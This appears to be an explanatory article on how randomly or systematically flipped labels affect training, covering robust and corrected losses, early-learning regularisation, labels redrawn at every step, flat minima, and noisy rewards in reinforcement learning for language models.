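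Each of the four examples has two coordinates and a true label of +1. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One example, at (1, 0), is much farther from the origin than the others. Long and Servedio call the example at (γ, 5γ) the "puller" and the two copies at (γ, −γ) the "penalizers". Any model with w₁ > 0 and w₂ = 0 classifies all four correctly.

For the logistic loss with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the scores are as follows:

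| Example | Input | Score with the best w₁ and w₂ = 0 | Score at the lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long example | (1, 0) | 3.04 | 2.92 |
| Puller | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.15 | 1.03 |
| Penalizers (two copies) | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Average loss | | 0.564 | 0.541 |

Without flips, gradient descent could keep raising w₁ until even the short examples had large margins. When one in ten copies of the long example is flipped to −1, the loss on those copies grows almost in proportion to w₁. This keeps w₁ near 3 and the short examples' scores close to zero. The model can then lower its loss by raising w₂, which increases the puller's score five times as fast as it reduces each penalizer's. At the minimum, w₂ is about 3.5 and the model misclassifies both penalizers. The second coordinate is therefore a spurious direction, even though the model has memorised nothing.

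These figures average over all possible flips, so more data would not change them. But they depend on the inputs having very different lengths. The logistic loss goes wrong only if γ is below about 0.057 at p = 0.1, or below about 0.0085 at p = 0.01.

Early stopping would help ordinary gradient descent on these examples. The first step from zero weights points along the sum of the inputs, (1.15, 0.15), which classifies all four correctly. Early stopping does not help boosting, a family of methods that combine many simple rules and adjust one rule's weight at a time. Long and Servedio rotate the four points so that the misleading solution lies along one coordinate, and boosting reaches it in the first round. They use a different dataset to show that limiting the total size of the weights can also fail.

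They also tested three boosting methods on simulated data with 21 yes-or-no features and p = 0.1. A majority vote of the features would have classified every example correctly before the flips, but the methods had average training errors of 27 to 33%. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examined a similar problem and found that mislabelled long examples and pullers had large loss weights, while each penalizer had a small one.

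### When the direction survives

The earlier linear example does not have this bias. Its input is yμ + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian, and its two classes are equally common. The true label times the score has a mean of w·μ and a random spread proportional to the length of w. For a fixed mean, more spread raises the average of any convex loss, with or without flips. The best w is therefore the shortest one that gives the chosen mean. It points along μ, and symmetric flips change only its length.

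With the squared loss, flips don't change the direction of the best weights, whatever the inputs. Those weights are the average of ỹx multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the inputs, and flips scale that average by 1 − 2p. The resulting classifier can still be poor. On the four examples above, least squares misclassifies both penalizers even when every label is correct, with weights of about (1.13, 2.10), and flips add no further errors.

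A more flexible model can also avoid the bias. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) shows that boosting with a convex loss learns the best classifier for Long and Servedio's data, at any flip rate below one half, if it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. A tree can give each distinct input its own score. At p = 0.1 with the logistic loss, all the scores settle at 2.2, the balance point found earlier, and the tree classifies every input correctly. Linear models still fail with a wider range of losses, including some that treat the two classes differently.

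Large neural networks are also flexible, so this kind of bias is probably a smaller danger for them than memorisation. Richer models need more data.

### Symmetric losses

Some losses protect even a restricted model. Write z for the margin and ℓ(z) for the loss. A flip changes z to −z, so the average loss on an example is (1 − p)ℓ(z) + pℓ(−z). If ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant C for every z, this becomes

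(1 − 2p)ℓ(z) + pC

A loss is called symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to a constant. If each label is flipped with probability p to a random other class, the average of a symmetric loss is only multiplied by 1 − pK/(K − 1) and shifted by a constant. As long as that factor is positive, the model with the lowest average loss on clean data also has the lowest on flipped data. With ten classes, this holds for p below 0.9.

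Up to scaling and added constants, the only convex symmetric loss is a straight line, ℓ(z) = 1 − z, which van Rooyen and colleagues call the unhinged loss. It gives every example the same loss weight throughout training, so clean examples never lose influence to flipped ones. For a linear model starting at zero, each step adds a multiple of the average of ỹx, so the weights always point in the direction of the first gradient step. That direction is correct on Long and Servedio's four examples.

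Because the unhinged loss has no minimum, training has to limit the size of the weights. Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that a strong penalty on squared weights makes other smooth convex losses behave nearly the same way. The penalty keeps the margins close to zero, where these losses are almost linear.

However, a fixed direction may be wrong from the start. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives an example in which every label is correct. Half of the data lie at (0.05, −0.1), a quarter at (1, 0) and a quarter close to (0.05, 1), all with the label +1. A linear model could classify them all, but the fixed direction is their average, about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the first group a slightly negative score. The unhinged loss keeps falling as the easy examples get larger margins, so training never shifts towards correcting the misclassified half.

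### Robustness at the cost of slow learning

Mean absolute error (MAE) is a symmetric loss with a lower limit. If the model gives the observed label probability q, the loss is 1 − q. An example raises the output for its label with a force of q(1 − q), compared with 1 − q under cross-entropy. This reduces the force of a flipped example that the model confidently contradicts, but it reduces the force of a difficult clean example just as much.

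In 2018, Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy (GCE), a compromise between cross-entropy and MAE. The loss is (1 − q^a)/a, for a between 0 and 1, and its force is q^a·(1 − q). It approaches cross-entropy as a falls to zero and equals MAE at a = 1.

| Probability q of the observed label | Cross-entropy | GCE, a = 0.5 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
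| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.09 |

With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so MAE starts with forces 100 times weaker than cross-entropy's. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) tested both losses on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Even with every label correct, MAE reached only 16.7% test accuracy, while cross-entropy reached 77.3%.

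Symmetric losses also do not rule out memorisation. Their guarantee applies to the average over unlimited data. On a fixed training set, a network that fits every observed label has an MAE of zero, whereas one that predicts every true label has an MAE of p. Weak gradients can delay memorisation, but memorising the flipped labels still lowers the training loss.

### Correcting the loss

If the flip rate is known, we can instead change the loss so that its average over flips equals the clean loss. The corrected loss ℓ̃ must satisfy two equations, one for each true label:

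- (1 − p)ℓ̃(z) + pℓ̃(−z) = ℓ(z)
- (1 − p)ℓ̃(−z) + pℓ̃(z) = ℓ(−z)

Multiplying the first by 1 − p and the second by p, then subtracting, gives the formula of Natarajan and colleagues for symmetric flips:

ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − p)ℓ(z) − pℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2p)

A version of the corrected loss also handles flip rates that differ between classes. With unlimited data, minimising the corrected loss is equivalent to minimising the clean loss, so a linear model trained this way classifies Long and Servedio's four examples correctly.

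The drawback of the corrected loss is its higher variance. A flip changes the corrected loss by 1/(1 − 2p) times as much as it changes the ordinary loss, so the variance due to flips grows by the square of that factor, 1/(1 − 2p)², which is also the factor in the number of samples needed.

For the logistic loss, ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, and the formula simplifies to

ℓ̃(z) = ℓ(z) − pz/(1 − 2p)

The extra term adds p/(1 − 2p) to every example's loss weight, or 0.125 at p = 0.1. This removes the reversal described earlier. With 90 clean and 10 flipped examples and a signal output of 3, the net push along the signal was −5.3. With the extra term, it is 90 × 0.172 − 10 × 1.078 = +4.7, the same as 100 clean examples give without the term.

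But flipped examples also push the model harder towards their own input noise, and the corrected loss has no lower bound. Suppose a model gives every example a margin of 10 in favour of its true class. At p = 0.1, each clean example then has a corrected loss of −1.25 and each flipped one +11.25, so nine clean examples cancel one flipped example. A network that memorises the flips can also give the flipped examples a margin of 10 in favour of their wrong labels, which lowers the average loss to −1.25. If every margin were 100, the average would be −12.5. A correction that is exactly right on average can therefore encourage memorisation on a fixed training set.

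A later variant, forward correction, avoids the unbounded loss. It uses the known or estimated flip rates to convert the model's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the observed labels, then applies ordinary cross-entropy. In the experiments of *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, at a stated noise level of 40%, forward correction scored 83.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.9% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 it scored only 31.1%, compared with 48.2% for cross-entropy.

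### Using the model's early predictions

Early-learning regularisation (ELR), the method proposed in that paper, doesn't need the flip rate. It relies on the network assigning many flipped examples to their true class before memorising them. For each training example, it keeps a running average t of the probabilities that the network has predicted so far. It then adds the following term to the cross-entropy loss, averaged over examples:

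λ·log(1 − q·t)

Here q is the list of current class probabilities, q·t is its dot product with t, and λ sets the strength of the term. The loss falls when the current prediction agrees with the earlier ones.

The gradient is easiest to follow with two classes. Let q now stand for the probability of the true class, and suppose that the running average has caught up with it. The added term then pushes the true class's output upwards by λ(q − 1/2), whatever the observed label. For λ = 2, the total push towards the true class is:

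| Probability q of the true class | Clean, cross-entropy | Flipped, cross-entropy | Clean, ELR | Flipped, ELR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.95 | +0.95 | −0.05 |

At this strength, ELR exactly swaps the sizes of the two pushes. Clean examples keep pushing after the network has learned them, while flipped examples push less as the network becomes more confident of the true class. But if the network already favours the wrong label, q is below one half and the same term reinforces the mistake.

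With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, ELR reached 89.2% accuracy at the stated 40% noise level, compared with 87.1% for GCE. When 40% of labels were flipped asymmetrically, ELR reached 90.1%, cross-entropy 80.1% and GCE 76.7%. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, ELR reached 29.8% and GCE 29.2%. This small lead fits the mechanism, since early predictions are unreliable when the network has learned little before it starts to memorise.

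### Changing the direction of the step

Another approach leaves the loss alone and alters the gradient. Mai (2026), in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, tests OrthoGrad, which removes the part of each gradient g that is parallel to the current weights w:

g − (g·w/‖w‖²)·w

It then rescales the gradient to its original length. Each small step changes the weights' direction without increasing their length much, which could hinder memorisation if fitting the flips requires larger weights.

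Mai trained small networks on 500 MNIST digits with 30% label noise, using five random starts. OrthoGrad raised the test accuracy of a convolutional network from 52.2% to 69.0%, while the network's accuracy on the noisy training labels fell from 96.8% to 71.2%. The test accuracy of a fully connected network rose only from 64.0% to 67.7%.

OrthoGrad's benefit did not carry over to larger problems. With 48,000 digits, the gradient was already almost at right angles to the weights, so there was little to remove. A ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% noise eventually memorised the wrong labels with or without OrthoGrad. Mai did not systematically compare OrthoGrad with early stopping or weight decay.

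### Which losses hold up in recent comparisons?

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared old and new losses after tuning weight decay separately for each one. Their α-MAE combines the unhinged loss with MAE, so that the unhinged part supplies a gradient where MAE's is weak. Test accuracies were:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, no flips | CIFAR-10, p = 0.4 | CIFAR-100, no flips | CIFAR-100, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
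| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 47.8% |
| MAE | 88.8% | 84.3% | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| GCE | 93.5% | 74.3% | 61.4% | 56.4% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 74.0% | 65.9% |

The unhinged loss does much better here than its worst case suggests. A deep network can learn features that make a simple average of each class work well. Fixing the norm of the network's score vector also kept the loss from falling without limit.

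GCE's advantage depends heavily on the training settings. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, also trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 at p = 0.4. They report 82.3% accuracy for GCE and 58.1% for cross-entropy, a gap of 24 percentage points, compared with fewer than five in the table. Lemire Paquin and colleagues found that a different learning-rate schedule raised GCE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.4% to 64.1%. In both papers, GCE does not help on CIFAR-10 when 40% of labels are flipped asymmetrically, a case that the guarantee for symmetric flips does not cover.

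Hu and Ma's two losses compare the observed label's probability with that of every other class. On the noisiest human-labelled version of CIFAR-10, the better of the two reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for GCE and 61.8% for cross-entropy. The gains were much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text, where the same loss reached 70.0%, GCE 69.1% and cross-entropy 68.0%. Several established robust losses, including GCE, stopped improving or lost accuracy late in training on CIFAR-100, as we would expect if they only delay memorisation.

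Neither comparison includes ELR. In its original tests, ELR reached 72.9% accuracy on Clothing1M, against 69.1% for cross-entropy, although differences in training make the figures hard to compare across papers. Its main weakness is that it relies on early predictions. Islam and colleagues found that when a corrupted image makes the wrong label plausible, networks can fit flipped examples as easily as clean ones, and methods that depend on networks learning clean examples first then fail.

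## What changes when the flips are redrawn at every step?

Gradient descent eventually fits a fixed flip, but a redrawn flip lasts for only one step.

### A limit on memorisation

With a fixed flip, the photograph's own noise coefficient moves in the same direction at every step until the network has fitted the wrong label. With redrawn flips, it moves up at some steps and down at others. If the photograph has margin m for its correct label, the average push on that margin is

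(1 − p)/(1 + e^m) − p/(1 + e^(−m)) = 1/(1 + e^m) − p

The expected gradient with respect to the margin m is zero at m = log((1 − p)/p), the balance point derived earlier, which is 2.2 at p = 0.1. Margins tend to move towards this value from either side.

With fixed flips, the balance point limited only what the network could achieve with the shared signal, and the network could get past that limit by fitting input noise. It can't do this when the flips are redrawn. A photograph looks the same whether its label is right or wrong at a given step, so no detail in it can be used to predict the flip.

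The network can still memorise correct labels through input noise, but only up to about this margin, so the training loss never approaches zero. This can be an advantage because redrawn flips keep the loss weights from vanishing. In ordinary training, a network that has memorised every label has tiny loss weights and almost stops learning, even if it has barely learned the signal.

### A network that memorises before it learns

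Huang and colleagues study this situation in a two-layer network on signal-plus-noise data. All the original labels are correct, and the input noise is exactly at right angles to μ. The network has two groups of R neurons, as in the two-stage theory for fixed flips, but each neuron squares its positive responses, so ReLU(z) becomes max(0, z)². Each training step works as follows:

1. Flip each of the n labels independently with probability p.
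2. Compute the gradient of the logistic loss on all n examples with these labels.
3. Update the weights, then discard the flips.

Squaring makes the update to a neuron proportional to its current response, so signal and noise coefficients both grow exponentially from a small start. Ignoring constants, the signal's growth rate is n·SNR² times that of the noise. If n·SNR² is 0.1, the signal coefficient doubles in the time it takes the noise coefficients to grow a thousandfold.

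The theorems cover this low-SNR case, where the SNR is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. They also require small initial weights, a small learning rate and a d of at least order n². The flip rate must lie between C·log(d)/√(Rn) and 1/C for some large constant C. The lower limit keeps the number of flips at each step close to its expected value, and the upper limit stops the flips from overwhelming the signal.

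Under these conditions, the two training methods have very different outcomes:

| | Ordinary gradient descent | Redrawn flips |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | As low as desired | Stays at a constant level |
| Signal coefficients | Stay close to their tiny initial scale | The largest reach a constant size |
| Noise coefficients | The largest for each example reaches at least 1 | Stay within a constant range |
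| Error on new examples | At least 24% | At most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) |

Each result holds with probability at least 1 − d^(−1/4).

Ordinary gradient descent fails partly because the network uses squared ReLU. In the earlier example with n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and σ = 1, the plain ReLU network of Kou and colleagues memorises its labels and still predicts well for signal lengths well between 10 and 100. With squared ReLU, the same data fall in the low-SNR range, where the noise grows exponentially at a faster rate than the signal and becomes much larger.

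### How the signal catches up

In the first phase, the margins are small and every loss weight is close to one half. Flips slow the growth of the signal and noise coefficients but do not stop it. By the end of this phase, the largest noise coefficient for each photograph is at least 0.1, while the signal coefficients are still tiny.

In the second phase, the noise coefficients fluctuate within a limited range and the signal keeps growing. To prove the first part, Huang and colleagues follow ι, the average squared noise coefficient of one photograph. While the signal is weak, ι is roughly the photograph's margin. Each step multiplies it by about

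- (1 + a/(1 + e^ι))² with probability 1 − p, or
- (1 − a/(1 + e^(−ι)))² with probability p,

where a is proportional to ησ²d/(nR).

The paper then shows that the squared distance between ι and a fixed level is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value, like a gambler's money in a game that favors the house. A supermartingale can still rise by luck, but Azuma's inequality limits how likely a large rise is. If no step changes the quantity by more than c, the probability that it rises by h or more within k steps is at most exp(−h²/(2kc²)). Here c is proportional to the learning rate η, and the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/η, so kc² shrinks as η does. With a small enough η, all n photographs very probably stay within range for the whole phase.

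The memorised noise then has little effect on predictions for a new photograph. Its overlaps with the photograph typically total only about √(n/d), and by the end of the phase the network's response to the signal is larger, with a constant size.

### Why label smoothing is different

Label smoothing replaces each label with fixed probabilities. With two classes and p = 0.1, every cow photograph gets the label "90% cow, 10% camel" at every step. The loss is (1 − p)ℓ(m) + pℓ(−m), which is exactly the average loss under redrawn flips, so the two methods have the same average gradient for any given weights. Huang and colleagues point out that training can still follow different paths, because redrawn flips add randomness.

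The squared ReLU network shows how the randomness can matter. In one of their simulations, a is about 0.125. Suppose a photograph's margin comes entirely from its own noise and has reached the balance point of 2.2. A step with the correct label multiplies its noise coefficients by 1.0125, and a step with a flipped label multiplies them by 0.8875. With smoothing, these effects cancel within every step and the coefficients stay where they are. With redrawn flips, nine correct steps and one flipped step multiply them by

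1.0125⁹ × 0.8875 ≈ 0.9925

They shrink by 0.75%, for the same reason that a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves less than the original amount. The noise therefore settles slightly below the balance point, where the average push on the signal is still positive. The signal loses much less to these fluctuations because each of its updates averages over many photographs, so it can grow and gradually replace the noise. With smoothing, by contrast, the average push on the signal falls to zero once noise has brought every margin to the balance point.

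This effect weakens as the steps get smaller. At a tenth of the learning rate, ten times as many steps produce only about a tenth of the shrinkage. But the theorem sets no lower limit on the learning rate. Its proof assumes that p is small enough to keep the noise clearly below the balance point, which is a stronger condition than the theorem's statement suggests. The guarantee may therefore not hold for extremely small steps.

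In *DisturbLabel*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) redrew a small share of the labels in each batch while training LeNet, an early image network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Redrawn labels improved test accuracy, while smoothed labels with the same average left it nearly unchanged. The gain was largest when data were scarce. Redrawing cut test error from 10.92% to 6.38% with 600 MNIST digits, and from 0.86% to 0.66% with the full training set.

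### Simulations, noisy photographs and training time

Huang and colleagues simulated n = 200 examples with d = 2,000, σ = 0.5, a signal of length 2 and p = 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero but predicted poorly. When the flips were redrawn at every step, the loss fluctuated around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily over 2,000 steps.

These settings are well outside the theorem's conditions. The dimension d is much too small, since n² is 40,000. The lower limit on p is about 0.12·C, which exceeds 0.1 for any C of 1 or more, and n·SNR² is 1.6, at the edge of the low-SNR range. The simulation suggests that redrawn flips can help more widely than the proof guarantees. In a larger set of simulations, with SNRs from 0.03 to 0.10 and up to 700 examples, redrawn flips led to perfect test accuracy over a wider range of settings than ordinary training did. They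 also helped at p = 0.3 and 0.4, and in a three-layer network with ordinary ReLU.

For a test on photographs, the team trained a 16-layer VGG network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class. They used a Fourier transform to split each image into coarse and fine patterns, added random noise to the fine ones, and reassembled the image. More noise meant a lower SNR. They trained for 5,000 epochs with the full dataset at every step, and redrew flips at p = 0.2. Redrawn flips gave higher test accuracy at every noise level, and the advantage grew with the noise.

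This matches the theory's prediction about SNR, but the experiment used only a fiftieth of the CIFAR-10 training set. A small training set is easier to memorise, so the advantage could be smaller with more images.

Redrawing the flips adds almost no computation to each step, but training needs more steps. Under the theory, training with redrawn flips takes about 1/(n·SNR²) times as many steps to reach a low test error as ordinary gradient descent takes to reach a suitably chosen training loss. If n·SNR² is 0.1, that is about ten times as many steps, ignoring constants. The signal needs the extra steps to grow, but ordinary gradient descent would gain little from them, because its signal coefficient stays small even in longer training.

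### Label noise and flat minima

The idea that fresh label noise can improve a network is older than these theorems and came from work on what happens after a network has fitted its training data. An overparameterised network can fit the data with many sets of weights, and label noise affects which set training reaches. Researchers call this implicit regularisation because it happens without a penalty term in the loss.

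*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) explains the effect by separating two kinds of direction in weight space. Moving along some directions changes the network's outputs on the training examples. When label noise pushes the weights in these directions, later steps pull them back, so they jitter within a distance of order √η. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process describes the same kind of motion, in which random knocks disturb a particle while a spring pulls it back. Moving along the other directions leaves the training outputs unchanged, so nothing pulls the weights back. The jitter makes the weights drift slowly and steadily along these directions, towards weights where small changes affect the training outputs less.

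Such weights lie in a flat minimum, a region where the training loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) prove in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that stochastic gradient descent with label noise settles where it would if the loss included a penalty on sharp minima. The penalty's strength depends on the learning rate, the amount of label noise and the batch size.

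Damian and colleagues also started training from weights that fitted every training label but predicted poorly. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent stays at such a point, because the gradient of every example is zero there. With flips redrawn at p = 0.2, the network moved to a flatter minimum and predicted much better. From the worse of two starting points, its test accuracy came within 1% of a network trained normally from random weights. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to Adam, a widely used optimiser, and finds that label noise with Adam favours sparse solutions, in which few weights matter.

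### How redrawn noise shrinks the weights

Fresh label noise can also move a network out of the lazy regime, where its features hardly change. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, prove this for a network without an activation function:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)

Training adjusts the R first-layer vectors wᵢ and the second-layer weights aᵢ, using the squared loss on one example at a time. The task is regression, so each step randomly shifts the label up or down by τ instead of flipping it. The weights start at the lazy scale, with each wᵢ of length about 1 and each aᵢ of size about 1/√R.

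Let e be the network's error on the current example, including the random shift. Writing out one step for both layers gives

change in ‖wᵢ‖² − change in aᵢ² = η²e²(aᵢ²‖x‖² − (wᵢ·x)²)

In a wide network the aᵢ are so small that the right-hand side is nearly always negative, and the first-layer weights shrink. In ordinary training, the shrinking stops once the network has fitted the labels, because e is then zero. Redrawn noise keeps e at around ±τ, so ‖wᵢ‖² keeps shrinking by a fraction of about η²τ² per step. For η = 0.01 and τ = 1, that fraction is one part in 10,000, and ‖wᵢ‖² halves in about 7,000 steps.

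Zhang and colleagues count a neuron as having left the lazy regime when wᵢ has moved more than 1/√R from its start. They prove that, with high probability, every neuron has done so by step

384·√(log R)/(τ²η²√R)

Doubling the noise cuts this time to a quarter. Once the weights are small, training proceeds much as if it had started from small weights, and the neurons turn towards the direction of the true solution. This could help, since Montanari and Urbani's networks learned more of the true pattern before memorising when they started with smaller second-layer weights.

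The proof analyses the two phases separately rather than following one network through both. The theorem shows that the neurons leave the lazy regime, but not that they shrink as far as the second phase requires. To show that much shrinkage, Zhang and colleagues replace the second layer's training with a simple random process that jumps between three values. They then analyse the second phase using gradient descent without label noise. The proof also requires a learning rate below 1/C⁹⁶ for a large constant C. Even if C were only 2, this limit would be about 10⁻²⁹.

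With a learning rate of 0.1, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs gained about 1.5 percentage points in test accuracy when the flips were redrawn at every step with p = 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. It also kept more of its accuracy when a given share of its weights was deleted. These runs used neither weight decay nor momentum, so the gain might be smaller with standard training settings, where weight decay already shrinks the weights.

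Another experiment tested the change of regime more directly by training a wide residual network on 64 CIFAR-10 images. Without label noise, the network's loss closely followed that of a linearised copy, which indicates lazy training. With label noise, the two losses diverged and the first-layer weights shrank noticeably.

### Datasets that already contain wrong labels

The theorems on redrawn flips start from correct labels, and Xie and colleagues explicitly assume them for their method. If an annotator has mislabelled a cow as "camel" and we then redraw flips at p = 0.1, the photograph has the label "camel" at 90% of the steps, so its margin for the wrong label still tends towards 2.2. If the network confidently answers "cow" with a score of 3, the average push towards "camel" falls only from 0.95 without flips to 0.85 with them. Redrawn flips limit how strongly the network memorises the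 annotator's mistake, but this calculation gives no reason to expect them to correct it.

Label smoothing has the same limitation and has had mixed results on such data. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites one study in which smoothing counteracted label noise, and another in which, at high noise levels, it made the estimated probabilities too uniform, which can reduce robustness.

*Noise against noise* (2021) reports that adding new random numbers to the label vectors at each step reduces the harm from wrong labels already in the data, whereas adding noise directly to the weights does not. In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested this label-noise method on the shopping photographs of Clothing1M and measured a final accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary training.

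Wei and colleagues' own method leaves the dataset's labels alone. It adds photographs that belong to none of the classes and gives them random labels, redrawn in every epoch. Test accuracy at the end of training was:

| Dataset and existing label errors | Ordinary training | With extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, p = 0.2 | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 0.5 | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 78.3% | 90.0% |
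| CIFAR-100, p = 0.5 | 48.6% | 54.1% |
| Clothing1M, errors from real data | 68.2% | 72.4% |

Early stopping would probably have achieved part of these gains, because ordinary training had memorised many wrong labels by the end. On Clothing1M, the advantage was 4.2 percentage points at the last epoch but 2.3 when each method used its best epoch.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the network can never finish fitting the changing labels, which leaves it less capacity to memorise the dataset's own errors. The method worked less well when the team blended the extra photographs with images from the CIFAR-10 classes. In a separate test with fixed random labels, adding photographs from the ten classes reduced accuracy, while adding enough photographs from outside those classes raised it.

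The randomness again seems to be essential. An older method called outlier exposure trains the network to give every class equal probability on the extra photographs, which produces the same average gradient as random labels. On CIFAR-10 at p = 0.4, outlier exposure reached 78.1% accuracy, barely above ordinary training at 77.9%, while redrawn labels on the same kind of extra photographs reached 86.3%.

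## Do flipped rewards act the same way in training language models?

Language models can learn from rewards for their own answers, and some of those rewards are wrong. Random reward errors weaken the push towards right answers by the same factor as randomly flipped labels do. An error that rewards the same wrong answer every time does more harm, because the model can learn to give that answer.

### How a model learns from marks

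In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model practises on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, works as follows:

1. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 for right or 0 for wrong, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on the code.
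3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. A gradient step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The right ones each have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the checker also marks one wrong answer as right, that answer and the two right ones each get +1.29, and the other five each get −0.77. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

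A false positive is a wrong answer marked right, and a false negative is a right answer marked wrong. Both are flipped labels on answers the model wrote itself.

### How random errors slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for b, the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a question. They write b as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where training adjusts the number z. The derivation has four steps:

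- A bad answer with advantage A pushes z by A(1 − b), and a good one pushes it by −A·b.
- A fraction b of the samples are bad, so the average push on z is −b(1 − b) times the gap between the average advantages of good and bad answers.
- Good answers have an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and bad ones have an average reward equal to the false-positive rate. The difference is J, which is 1 minus both error rates. Dividing by the standard deviation of the marks, σ, gives an advantage gap of J/σ.
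- A small change in z changes b by b(1 − b) times as much.

Together these give

db/dt = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²

where t counts training steps. If J is positive, b falls towards zero. If J is zero, b has no systematic tendency to move, and if J is negative, b rises towards one. When both error rates equal p, J is 1 − 2p, the factor by which symmetric flips shrink the signal in the first gradient step.

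With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 0.6. When half the answers are bad, σ is 0.49, compared with 0.50 for perfect marks, so the model learns 61% as fast. The delay grows as the model improves. Solving the equation from b = 50% gives these training times, in units of 1/η:

| Bad answers fall from 50% to | Perfect marks | J = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
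| 1% | 19.7 | 84 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 776 | 12 |

When nearly every answer is right and the marks contain no errors, almost all of them are 1, so their standard deviation σ is tiny. Dividing by σ then amplifies the effect of the few remaining mistakes on the update. False negatives keep σ near 0.46, which removes this amplification. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but this underestimates the slowdown for a model close to perfect.

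They summarise their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that while J is positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. In supervised training with the logistic loss, by contrast, flips stop the margin from growing past a balance point, even when they are redrawn at every step. With flipped rewards, the average reward is the false-positive rate plus J(1 − b), which is a straight line in b. Random errors only rescale and shift the average reward, as they do the average loss for symmetric losses such as mean absolute error, so a model that is always right still scores highest.

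The result has two exceptions. If a model never answers a question correctly, training has no right answer to reinforce. Many training runs also penalise the model for moving away from its original version, and b then settles where the penalty balances the reward. That level depends on J, so random errors do affect the outcome.

### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, without that penalty on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the mark on each answer independently and ran each setting five times. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

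| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy changed in the predicted direction on both sides of J = 0. The training software may have contributed to the collapse at J = −0.1, because it gave zero reward to answers over the length limit. If a failing model writes longer answers, these zero rewards add false negatives and lower J further.

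False positives did more harm than false negatives at J = 0.3. The equation predicts this for a weak model and the reverse for a nearly perfect one. At b = 0.87, it predicts that the model learns more than twice as fast with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives, because false positives affect bad answers, which far outnumber the good answers that false negatives affect.

Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind the clean ones, so the test does not establish that both end at the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues leave the question of final accuracy open.

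### Training on a wrong answer key

Zhu and Kang (2026) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier work had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key made entirely of supposedly wrong answers and reached an accuracy within 5% of that from correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 entries from that key and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

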